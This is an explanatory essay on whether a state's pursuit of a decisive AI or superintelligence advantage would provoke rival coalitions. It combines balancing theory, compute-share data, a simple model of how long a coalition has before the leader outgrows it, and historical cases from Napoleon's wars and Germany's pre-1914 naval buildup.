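# Does the pursuit of decisive AI advantage provoke rival coalitions?

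## What is a decisive AI advantage, and who is seeking one?

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, even if they combined. Nobody has one today. Some people in government and the AI industry think one is attainable because AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled humans at most cognitive work, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with the only superintelligence might out-invent and outfight everyone else. International relations theorists have long worried that when a state seeks this kind of dominance, others will notice and arm, form alliances or attack, which may leave the state seeking dominance less safe than before.

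The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has it when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That is a much higher bar than being strong. Mateusz, who examined the concept for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates it from being "merely much more powerful" than an opponent, and offers Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as cases. The United States outclassed its enemies in all three wars and, by Mateusz's count, failed each time to get the government it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have resisted every attempt at contact. (That one proves less than it seems to, since no great power has had much reason to try hard.)

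Ordinary leads are more common than decisive ones. A country can have better models, more customers or better drones and still be unable to dictate to other countries. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. This large commercial lead does not give the United States the means to disarm China.

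### What a decisive military advantage would take

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give its first developer a decisive military advantage.

A decisive advantage would require, among other things, that military capability increase very rapidly or all at once. Advantage is relative, so if each improvement in AI brought only a modest military gain, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level. Slow progress could still end in dominance if nobody interfered, but Katzke and Futerman think that unlikely because rivals who saw where the project was heading could coerce the state behind it, or attack, before it finished. They also write about superintelligence rather than AGI for this reason. Much of the benefit of AGI might come from spreading it through an economy, as with the machines of the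 Industrial Revolution, and a country that developed it second could do that too.

The other condition is the power to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed state protects itself by threatening to retaliate, and the threat works as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Even an attacker sure of winning the war might hold back, because it would lose cities. To defeat deterrence, a superintelligence would have to find and destroy hidden submarines and mobile launchers, stop every missile in flight, or disable the systems leaders use to order a launch. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence could do something like this. They say they don't argue for the assumption because they want to test the case for racing on its own premises.

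Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about much in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, and one of them, the political scientist James Fearon, challenges this assumption about deterrence. He argues that if AI could break into the command network, the defender can disconnect it from all other networks. If AI could build a perfect missile shield, the defender can smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI could predict a general's plans, the general can decide by tossing a coin. His broader argument is that a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time, against a unique arrangement of forces, and nobody can rehearse it at full scale. A more intelligent AI would still lack the information that such a rehearsal would provide. Even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through factories,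 budgets and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree.

Fearon uses North Korea as an example. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, with a far larger arsenal, has not been able to coerce it into giving them up. He expects nuclear weapons to protect a state without advanced AI from one that has it in the same way. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most pressing problems. He also allows that AI might weaken existing deterrents, which would set off a costly arms race to restore them.

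In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon's argument seems stronger for any AI whose abilities can be described, because the defender has many fairly simple counter-moves, but neither side has evidence about an AI whose abilities nobody can describe.

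Rivals' behaviour, though, may depend less on whether deterrence works than on whether leaders believe it does. Karl Mueller makes this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that a government that feared a disarming strike might attack first even if such a strike was technically impossible.

### How states respond to a stronger power

Hegemony is one state's dominance over the others in a system, as the United States has dominated the Americas since about 1900. A decisive AI advantage would amount to hegemony over the whole world, with no prospect of successful resistance.

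Balancing means opposing a stronger or more threatening power. A state can balance internally by building its own strength, as the Soviet Union did when it built an atomic bomb after Hiroshima, or externally by allying with others, as France and Russia did against Germany in the 1890s. Bandwagoning means joining the stronger or more threatening side. Italy did this when it entered World War II beside Germany in June 1940, with France close to collapse.

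Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. A Gulf state that bought American chips and ran Chinese models on them would be hedging. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes a related ambition among middle powers, which have substantial resources but cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to depend less on both countries by becoming strong in some part of the AI supply chain. Segal is unsure whether this is realistic.

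A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. If a country builds missile defences to protect its cities, its neighbour can no longer count on being able to retaliate, so it builds more missiles. Rendall and colleagues think that the mere possibility of a takeover through superintelligence could create an intense security dilemma between the United States and China. Good intentions would not help much, because a government that races only out of fear of coming second looks a lot like one that wants to rule when seen from abroad.

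### Who says they want it, and who is suspected of wanting it

The most explicit official call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2024. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported this as the top item among 32 recommendations. The Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, can only give advice. AI is one of many topics it covers. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) also discusses undersea competition, commodity markets and Chinese diplomacy in Latin America. A month after the 2024 call, Katzke and Futerman judged that it had not yet had much influence on American policy. The dominant view in Washington was still that the country should keep a general technological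 lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

President Trump has since used stronger language. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming, in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China "and all others" and will continue to. His administration has also announced that it seeks "global AI dominance". Congress broadly supports staying ahead; Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported support from both parties at a hearing in June.

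"Whoever wins, wins" suggests a belief in a decisive advantage, but it doesn't define winning, and "dominance" can mean selling the most chips and models. The administration's conduct fits the commercial reading better. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 processors to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to do that if it were convinced that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy. The people who openly argue for military supremacy through AI are mainly private advocates, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who both argued in 2024 that democracies should hold the lead.

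The United States says it aims to lead and dominate in AI, but it is not very precise about what either means, so rivals could infer a worse aim. Katzke and Futerman think that talk of what Amodei calls "robust military superiority" gives the Chinese and Russian governments a clear reason to worry about their security.

The evidence on China is thinner, and most of it suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and behavior are not those of a country trying to build it before the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is in such a race, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the matter. Mateusz reached a similar view in early 2025,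 arguing that China's Communist Party treats AI as one major priority among several and cares mostly about particular applications. On this account, the Party wants China to lead in AI and to gain economic, political and military strength from it, which falls well short of seeking world domination. Mateusz also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who observed that the Commission's 2024 report gave no evidence for its claims that Beijing intends to build AGI for a decisive advantage.

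Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The Commission's 2026 report describes the Chinese army as actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. Public silence is also weak evidence of restraint, since a government that was behind and meant to catch up would have good reason to keep quiet.

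American officials infer aims that go further than anything Beijing has declared. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that China deliberately releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make the world dependent on them. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the Commission sees a campaign to reshape the global order and weaken the United States. Both inferences may be right, but neither describes a bid for superintelligence. Dependence on Chinese software would give China market power, and an army that seeks better chips wants them for better weapons.

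A mistaken inference that China is racing can become self-fulfilling. Mateusz fears, as do Rendall and colleagues, that even if China is not racing now, it will feel compelled to start once Washington acts as though it were.

### How large the American lead is

Every model at the frontier of AI capability since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI explains that a separate figure, a four-month lag since January 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The American lead looks smaller in raw test scores. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in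 AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The two results are compatible because a small difference in scores can represent several months of progress.

The American lead is far wider in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The gap in ownership is even wider. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Segal puts the American share at about 75% and China's at about 15% for May 2025, but he measures the performance of chip clusters, so the difference between his 15% and Epoch AI's 10% doesn't necessarily mean that China has lost ground.

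All of these numbers are quite uncertain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Chinese firms have also used Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, which a count of chips in China would miss. Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

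A seven-month lead in models is far from decisive in Bostrom's sense. It could become decisive only if AI advanced enormously within those seven months, which is Katzke and Futerman's speed condition. The advantage in compute would then matter more, because the leader could run more copies of the new system and use them to develop its successor. Segal thinks that if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, the gap between leaders and followers could grow until the middle powers can never catch up.

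### What an effective response requires

Rivals can stop or offset such a lead only if it threatens their interests, they detect it, and they build up enough power. A state that wants only a certain level of safety and wealth may let another pull ahead, while a state that cares about rank will object to almost any gap. Gains in AI are hard to detect because nobody can count them like planes or missiles. Rivals can build up power separately or in a counter-coalition, a group of actors that cooperate to limit or defeat a stronger one. Each member of such a group will be tempted to leave the expense to the others.

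Finally, they have to do all this before the leader can defeat whatever they assemble. A gradual rise would give them years, but the very rapid jump that could make an AI advantage decisive might give them only months. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test its own bomb.

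## Why would threatened states combine, and when would it be too late?

Most countries could not build a superintelligence alone, so their best hope of resisting a state that had one would be to pool their strength. International relations scholars have argued for decades about how often threatened states do this. Kenneth Waltz and Stephen Walt, two of the most influential, expect balancing to be much more common than bandwagoning, but they disagree about what provokes it.

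### Power or threat

Waltz argues that because no world government protects states from one another, each has to look after itself, and any state that becomes much stronger than the rest could one day turn on them. He therefore expects states that are free to choose to tend to join the weaker of two coalitions. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he treats power as a means to safety and says that a state runs risks if it has too little or too much, since too much makes others combine against it.

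Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that weaker states worry about what a dominant power will do in future, even if it is restrained today. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), treat this as a commitment problem, meaning that a rising state cannot bind itself to keep its promises once it is stronger. Its government might change its mind, or a more aggressive one might replace it. They argue that all balancing comes from such problems, because states that could trust each other's promises would make a deal and avoid the expense of balancing. If China could irrevocably give up its claims in the South China Sea, for instance, they see little reason for its neighbours to balance against it. A state with a decisive AI advantage would have an extreme version of this problem, since nobody could punish it for breaking its promises.

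Walt thinks power alone explains too little about how states choose allies. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, yet more countries allied with the United States, including Japan and most of Western Europe. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that states balance against threats, which they judge by a rival's total power, how close it is, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. A strong state that is far away and seems fairly harmless may therefore meet little opposition.

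A decisive AI advantage would, almost by definition, score high on Walt's first and third factors, aggregate power and offensive capability. Proximity would probably matter less than usual. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that the ability to project power shrinks with distance, but a cyberattack can cross an ocean about as easily as a border. The remaining factor is intentions. In Walt's theory, a leading state can prevent some opposition by reassuring other states, whereas in Waltz's, reassurance achieves little. Walt seems closer to the truth for ordinary leads, but as a lead becomes closer to decisive, the commitment problem gets worse and Waltz's pessimism becomes more plausible.

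Waltz expected a balance against the United States to return after the Soviet collapse, but admitted that his theory could not predict when. This weakness matters a great deal for AI, because a balance that returns after 30 years would be too late for states with only one or two years to stop a leader. Waltz explained the delay by the shortage of other great powers that could form a coalition, and thought the wait would look like "the blink of an eye" in historical perspective. He also allowed that a hegemon can suppress balancing among the states it leads, as he thought the United States had done in Europe.

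### Why states wait, or join the leader

Coalitions are often late because each member would like someone else to do the fighting. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, try to explain why this happened before the Second World War but not the First. In both cases Germany threatened to dominate Eastern Europe and faced much the same great powers. In 1914 the continental powers rushed to support their allies almost unconditionally, but in 1938 and 1939 Germany's opponents each tried to leave the others to confront it.

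Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders acted differently in the two periods because their beliefs about whether attack or defence was easier had changed. Before 1914 most expected short wars and quick victories. If an ally might collapse within weeks, its partners had to help immediately and with everything they had, even if the ally had been reckless. Christensen and Snyder call this "chain-ganging", because when one member of a chain gang falls off a cliff, the others are dragged along. By the late 1930s leaders remembered the trenches and expected any attack to be slow and exhausting. They thought another country could probably hold Germany off alone, and that even a victorious Germany would come out of the war weakened. Buck-passing, or leaving the fighting to others, therefore seemed fairly safe and seemed to require little sacrifice. Leaders were wrong both times, because defence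 was strong in 1914 and attack was much easier by the late 1930s, when Hitler could defeat isolated targets one at a time.

Ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union is a common alternative explanation for why threatened states failed to combine in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder reject it because republican France and tsarist Russia disagreed about politics just as deeply, yet still formed a tight alliance before 1914.

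If the same logic applies to AI, rivals' conduct will depend on how well they think they can defend themselves. Leaders who share James Fearon's confidence that nuclear weapons would still deter a superintelligent opponent can leave others to oppose it. Leaders who expect a disarming strike have reason to combine early and to back even a reckless ally. China is less able than most states to rely on others to oppose the United States. Waltz argued that when there are only two great powers, neither can count on smaller states to counter the other, because they are too weak. The middle powers, though, can rely on China to oppose the United States.

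Savic and Shirkey think scholars have paid too much attention to buck-passing, or leaving other states to do the balancing, and too little to delay. In their formal model, states are more tempted to delay balancing than to pass the buck. Waiting postpones the expense and may reveal whether the threat is real. In the 1930s, Britain and France hoped that rearmament would leave them better placed to confront Germany in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. Delay can be sensible if the gap is shrinking, but if the leader is pulling away, each year of delay makes balancing harder.

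States are also more likely to delay when they don't know how strong the leader is. Savic and Shirkey find that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities hampers balancing more than uncertainty about its intentions. A government that knows its rival's strength can work out how large a response it would need if the rival proved hostile. Without that knowledge, it can't tell how much to build, even if it is sure the rival is hostile.

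Some states don't want to stop the leader. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, criticises Walt for defining bandwagoning as giving in to a threat and for studying only states that faced serious threats. Such states are likely to balance, so a study limited to them will find a lot of balancing. Schweller argues that states usually balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get something they want. Stalin, for example, joined the war against Japan in 1945 mainly for the spoils. Countries with no grudge against the leader and little to fear from it can also be drawn to the winning side by what they stand to gain. Revolutionary and Napoleonic France gained alliances with Spain, Russia, Austria and Prussia as it grew, and Nazi Germany secured pacts with Poland, Romania, Hungary and others.

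Schweller's point seems especially relevant to AI because a leader could offer friendly governments advanced chips, new medicines, protection from their neighbours or cheap access to its models. Savic and Shirkey add that states which depend economically on a rising power, and have no good substitute for it, are more likely to bandwagon with it. A country whose hospitals, banks and army ran on the leader's AI would be in that position.

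### How much time a coalition has

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these obstacles interact with speed. Defense Priorities points out that no single measure of power works for all states, and one well-known index adds up steel production, energy use, urban population and the like, so it would miss most of what matters in AI.

Suppose the leader has 40 units of power and two rivals have 35 and 25. Together the rivals have 60, but allies waste some of their strength because they duplicate work, use equipment that doesn't fit together, argue about command and keep forces at home in case they fall out. If the rivals can use 80% of their total, they have 48 units, still more than the leader has.

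The leader's obvious counter-move is to buy off one of the two rivals. If the weaker rival agrees to stay neutral, the stronger has 35 units against the leader's 40. If the stronger rival agrees, the weaker has only 25. The leader therefore needs just one deal to win and can offer generous terms to get it. With more rivals, a single defection would matter less, but each rival could also more easily assume that the others would manage without it.

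Even without a bribe, the weaker rival has a reason to hesitate, since its partner might turn on it next. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) studies this problem among members of a junta. It builds on a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin in which the stronger side always wins. In that model, the weaker of two partners refuses to help remove the strongest member, because its partner would remove it afterwards. Polborn and Polborn make the outcome uncertain. A side with strength *a* beats a side with strength *d* with probability *a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α), where a higher α makes the stronger side more likely to win.

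With the example's numbers, α set at 2 and no wasted strength, their formula gives the two rivals a 69% chance of beating the leader together. The weaker rival would then have a 34% chance against its former partner. Its overall chance of winning is therefore about 23%, slightly worse than the 25% share it has if everyone stays at peace, so it declines to join an attack. The stronger rival's chance is about 46%, well above its peacetime share of 35%, so it wants to attack. Polborn and Polborn also find cases in which partners attack together even though both expect to fight each other later, and others in which the middle player starts the fight alone because the weakest will then have to join it. They don't intend the model as a direct account of wars between states. Countries can rarely eliminate each other as easily as members of a junta can, so weak allies should have less to fear from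 their partners than the model suggests.

Even if the rivals overcome all this and are willing to combine, they have to do it before the leader outgrows them. If they stay at 48 units, a leader growing by 10% a year passes them in about 1.9 years, and one that doubles every year passes them in about 3.2 months. The table shows how the deadline changes with the share of their strength that the allies can use.

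| Share of strength the coalition can use | Usable units | Leader grows 10% a year | Leader doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | already too late | already too late |
| 70% | 42 | 6 months | 26 days |
| 80% | 48 | 1.9 years | 3.2 months |
| 90% | 54 | 3.1 years | 5.2 months |
| 100% | 60 | 4.3 years | 7 months |

If cooperation is less than two-thirds effective, the coalition is weaker than the leader from the start. Above that level, better cooperation gives the coalition years more if the leader grows slowly, but only months more if it grows quickly. If the leader doubles its strength every year, even perfectly cooperating allies have only seven months before it overtakes them.

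The rivals would probably grow too. The deadline in years is then ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*G*/*g*), where *L* is the leader's power, *C* is the coalition's usable power, and *G* and *g* are the factors by which the leader's and the coalition's power multiply each year. If the leader grows by 10% a year and the rivals by 5%, the deadline moves from 1.9 years to 3.9. If they grow equally fast, the leader never passes them. Against a leader that doubles every year, 10% growth gives the rivals only about two more weeks, but 50% growth extends the deadline to 7.6 months and 80% growth extends it to 21 months. Because faster growth compounds while better cooperation raises the coalition's strength only once, rivals facing a very fast leader would do better to copy its technology than to perfect their alliance, if they had to choose.

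The longer a static coalition takes to form, the slower the leader must be growing for the coalition to stop it. A coalition that needs six months can stop a leader that grows by less than about 44% a year. The limit falls to 20% if the coalition needs a year, and to about 9.5% if it needs two.

A leader that has just passed the coalition in strength is still far from able to dictate to it. In Polborn and Polborn's formula, two sides of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. With α at 2, the leader needs three times the coalition's strength, or 144 units, for a 90% chance. A leader that doubles every year takes about 22 months to reach that level, and one that grows by 10% a year takes more than 13 years. The coalition could use that extra time to inflict enough damage to make the leader settle, but its position would be getting worse as it fought.

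### Escape velocity

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument about superintelligence. It argues that a power becomes a hegemon if it reaches "escape velocity", a self-sustaining threshold of power, before threatened rivals can recognise the threat, coordinate and act. The essay weighs how much power the leader has and how fast it is gaining more against how readily its rivals combine, which it calls their "coalescability", and how much power they have when they do.

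The author argues that whether threatened states can combine in time depends on how fast the leader expands. The author thinks Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan did well at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed once their expansion slowed. Superintelligence might remove that slowdown by doing people's work and improving itself. The author imagines a company growing from about $10 billion in yearly revenue to tens of trillions in under four years. Thousandfold growth in four years is more than fivefold a year, and at that rate the leader in the example would pass 48 units in less than six weeks. If the transition took ten years, the author thinks a hegemon would be much less likely. If it took decades, China and the middle powers would have many chances to combine.

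"Self-sustaining" is an important condition that the arithmetic leaves out. A leader that has passed its rivals can still fall back if they can interrupt its growth. Coalition members can withhold any chips, machine tools or minerals the leader depends on them for, and can attack its data centres if those are vulnerable. The leader escapes only when nothing its rivals can do would stop the gap from widening. That might happen well after it passes 48 units, or it could happen before, if the leader had already secured everything it needed for rapid growth.

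The essay's historical evidence is weaker than its logic. All three of its would-be hegemons lost, so they can't show how often a fast leader succeeds. Its best example of coalescability is the alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union against Germany, but the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and joined the other side only after he invaded in 1941. The alliance shows that bitter enemies can cooperate once one of them is under attack, but it is poor evidence that they will do so in time against a lead that nobody has yet used.

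The argument also depends on AI capability turning into usable power about as fast as it grows. Much of a country's power comes from soldiers, factories, ships and loyal allies, which better software does not quickly multiply. If only 10 of the leader's 40 units come from AI and those double every year while the rest stay the same, the leader takes about ten months to pass 48, compared with 3.2 months if everything doubles. If each doubling of AI capability adds only 10% to total power, the deadline goes back to 1.9 years. Engineers might also need a year to build weapons around a new breakthrough, which would give rivals who noticed it at once an extra year to respond.

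These delays don't help forever. In the case where only 10 units come from AI, the leader has 110 after three years. An AI that could design and run factories might also shorten the delays, and some uses, such as breaking into computer networks, need few factories. The essay recommends tracking AI companies' revenue and countries' shares of computing power, but these indicators would reveal little about this conversion.

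AI could also speed up the coalition. It could help governments analyse intelligence, draft agreements, plan joint operations and make their forces work together. If that cut the time a coalition needed from a year to three months, the coalition in the example could act just before a leader that doubles every year passed it. But coalitions are slow largely because their members disagree about how much each should contribute and fear what their partners will do afterwards. Better planning software would not resolve either problem, and AI might help each government find better ways to leave the first move to others.

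A commenter on the essay added that copies of one AI, or different AIs from one company, can probably coordinate much better than AIs from rival developers. If so, the leader would benefit more from AI coordination than a coalition whose members each insisted on using their own systems. The allies could all adopt the same model, but the others would have to trust the member that built it.

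## Which past bids for hegemony were defeated by coalitions?

European coalitions have usually stopped would-be hegemons. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, writes that balancing has blocked hegemony in Europe for the last thousand years. But the coalitions often took a decade or more to form, and some states on the winning side had first spent years helping the would-be hegemon.

### When the great powers balanced

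Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, build on their earlier study of the European great powers, which runs from 1495 to 1999. That study takes the size of armies as its main measure of strength on land. It works out what share of the great powers' total the strongest state had, then looks at whether other great powers allied against it and how many did so. They systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leaders. The dividing line was about a third of the great powers' combined military strength. (Leading sea powers met much less opposition, as Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found.)

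When the leader has a third of the total strength, the other powers together have twice as much, but allies never use all their strength. A coalition of everyone else would need to use half of its strength to match that leader. It would need two-thirds against a leader with 40% of the total, and all of it against a leader with half. The great powers tended to act when the leader had about a third, while a badly organised coalition could still win.

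One problem with this finding is that cause and effect can run in both directions. A state fighting a coalition will raise as many soldiers as it can. France introduced mass conscription in August 1793, when it was already at war with Austria, Prussia and Britain, and soon had by far the largest army in Europe. The coalition had helped to produce the concentration of power to which it was supposedly responding. The threshold also may not carry over to AI. The United States has far more than a third of the world's AI compute, but nobody can yet use data centres to invade a country, as a French king with a third of Europe's soldiers could invade the Netherlands.

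### Why Napoleon's enemies lost until 1813

Napoleon took power in France in 1799. Britain made peace with him in 1802 but went back to war in May 1803, partly because he had annexed Piedmont and imposed a new constitution on Switzerland. Britain then needed two years to find allies on the continent.

In 1805 Britain, which had plenty of money and ships but few soldiers, agreed to pay Austria and Russia to fight. Prussia had a large army but stayed neutral, hoping to get Hanover, the British king's German territory. The allies planned to join their armies and overwhelm the French. But Napoleon marched from the Channel coast to the Danube in about six weeks, surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm and forced it to surrender before the Russians arrived. In December he beat the Russians and the remaining Austrians at Austerlitz, and Austria made peace that month. Prussia had been about to give Napoleon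 an ultimatum, but instead signed a treaty with him and took Hanover.

Prussia changed its mind and went to war in October 1806. By then Austria was too weak to help, and Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt before Russian troops could arrive. He beat the Russians the following June. Tsar Alexander I then became his ally and joined his trade blockade of Britain, while Prussia lost about half its territory.

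Austria went to war with France again in 1809. This time Russia was formally on France's side, and Prussia was too frightened to join the war. Napoleon won at Wagram in early July, and Austria signed an armistice a week later. Britain sent about 40,000 men to open a second front in the Netherlands, but they landed at the end of July, after the armistice.

In all three wars, at least one of the large continental armies stayed out, and Napoleon beat the rest before they could combine. Rosecrance and Lo (1996) argue in *Balancing, Stability, and War* that states did not balance against Napoleon at all, although he threatened the international system as much as the Soviet Union did after 1945. This seems too strong, since Austria attacked him twice in four years and lost a great deal of territory each time, and Britain fought him almost without a break. But if balancing means a joint effort by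 most of the threatened states, Rosecrance and Lo are right about the years before 1813.

Part of the explanation is that the continental powers also feared one another. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that a great power facing a potential hegemon must always worry about its neighbours too. Opposing the hegemon uses up soldiers and money that the state may need against a neighbour, and gives that neighbour the chance to ally with the hegemon. Siding with the hegemon protects the state from its neighbours but makes hegemony more likely. On this view, a state will oppose the hegemon if it can do so without exposing itself to its neighbours, and will mix the two strategies if both are dangerous.

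This fits Napoleon's enemies quite well. Austria and Prussia were rivals for influence in Germany, Austria and Russia were rivals in the Balkans, and all three had recently divided Poland and had to watch one another there. If Austria had won the war of 1805 without much damage, Prussia would have faced a stronger rival in Germany, so it had a reason to stay neutral, even though that choice looks foolish in hindsight.

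By 1812 Napoleon seemed too powerful to resist. Fiammenghi adds a further stage to Waltz's warning about having too much power in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*. Once no group of opponents can defeat a state, they have to join it, and more power makes it safer again. Austria and Prussia behaved as if Napoleon had reached that stage. He had married the Austrian emperor's daughter, and both countries sent troops with him when he invaded Russia in June 1812. He took perhaps 600,000 men and lost most of them by the end of the year.

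The coalition came together in steps over the next eight months:

- In December 1812 the general in charge of the Prussian contingent made his own truce with the Russians, without permission from his king.
- In February 1813 Prussia allied with Russia, and in March it declared war on France.
- In May Napoleon raised a new army and won two battles in Saxony, but he had lost so many horses in Russia that he couldn't pursue the armies he had beaten. He accepted an armistice in June.
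- During the armistice Britain promised money to Russia and Prussia. Austria offered to mediate, and secretly agreed to join the allies if Napoleon turned down its terms.
- He did turn them down, and in August Austria declared war. For the first time, Napoleon was fighting all four of the other great powers at once.

The allies also had a plan to counter Napoleon's skill as a general. Whichever of their armies met Napoleon himself would fall back, while the others attacked his subordinates. They didn't follow the plan perfectly, and he beat them at Dresden in late August, but they won most of the other battles that summer. In October they brought more than 300,000 men to Leipzig against roughly 200,000 and drove him out of Germany. His German allies began to change sides. In the Treaty of Chaumont in March 1814, the four powers each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make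 a separate peace. Paris fell at the end of that month and Napoleon abdicated in April.

This coalition held when the earlier ones had collapsed because Napoleon's enemies had spent the years since 1806 copying his methods, and had learned that cooperating with him hadn't made them much safer. Prussia in particular had reorganised its army, opened the officer corps to commoners and trained reserves, so it could field far more men in 1813 than the peace terms allowed. It had also tried neutrality and then alliance with Napoleon, and had ended up smaller, poorer and full of French garrisons.

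But the main change was that Napoleon had lost his army in Russia. Austria and Prussia joined him when he was strongest and turned on him once he was weak, which is roughly the opposite of what a simple theory of balancing predicts. Even then the coalition might have split. In November 1813 the allies, at Austria's urging, offered terms that would have left Napoleon on his throne with a France reaching to the Rhine. He delayed, and they withdrew the offer. The case shows that a coalition can finish off a hegemon that has made a catastrophic mistake, but it provides little evidence of what would have happened to Napoleon if he had stayed out of Russia.

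### Germany's fleet and the coalition it was meant to prevent

Germany's case was different because most of its opponents had aligned against it before war began in 1914. It is also a more useful example for an argument about technology, since its leaders caused much of the alarm by building up the navy rather than by conquest.

The first part of the coalition formed for reasons unrelated to naval power. Germany had been allied with Austria-Hungary since 1879 and with Italy since 1882, and a secret treaty with Russia had helped to keep France isolated. In 1890 the government of Kaiser Wilhelm II let the Russian treaty lapse. France and Russia agreed a military convention in 1892, which took effect in early 1894 and committed each to fight if Germany attacked the other. Frendem's point about neighbours applies here too, because an alliance affects all its members' neighbours and can lead them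 to form their own.

Britain stayed outside both groups. In the 1890s it saw France and Russia, its rivals in Africa and Asia, as the more likely enemies. Then Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz became head of the navy office in Berlin in 1897 and persuaded the German parliament to pay for a battle fleet. The Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38.

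Tirpitz did not expect to outbuild the Royal Navy, and under what became known as his risk theory, he didn't have to. Britain might still win a war against a German fleet about two-thirds the size of its own, but it would lose so many ships that France or Russia could then threaten it. He expected a British government that understood this to avoid a fight with Germany and make concessions on colonies and other matters.

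Tirpitz knew the theory had a weak spot. For years the fleet would be big enough to worry the British but too small to deter them. He called this period the danger zone, and wanted German diplomats to keep relations calm until it was over. He had some reason to be nervous. In 1904 Britain's senior admiral, Sir John Fisher, suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew any larger, but the king didn't take up the idea.

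The theory also assumed that Britain would remain on bad terms with France and Russia, that it could not afford to build much faster, and that it would keep its ships spread around the world. All of these assumptions failed within about ten years:

- In 1902 Britain allied with Japan, which made it easier to bring ships home from East Asia.
- In April 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes. France accepted Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain accepted French ambitions in Morocco.
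- From late 1904 Fisher moved battleships back to home waters.
- In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own.
- In August 1907 Britain and Russia settled their disputes over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet.

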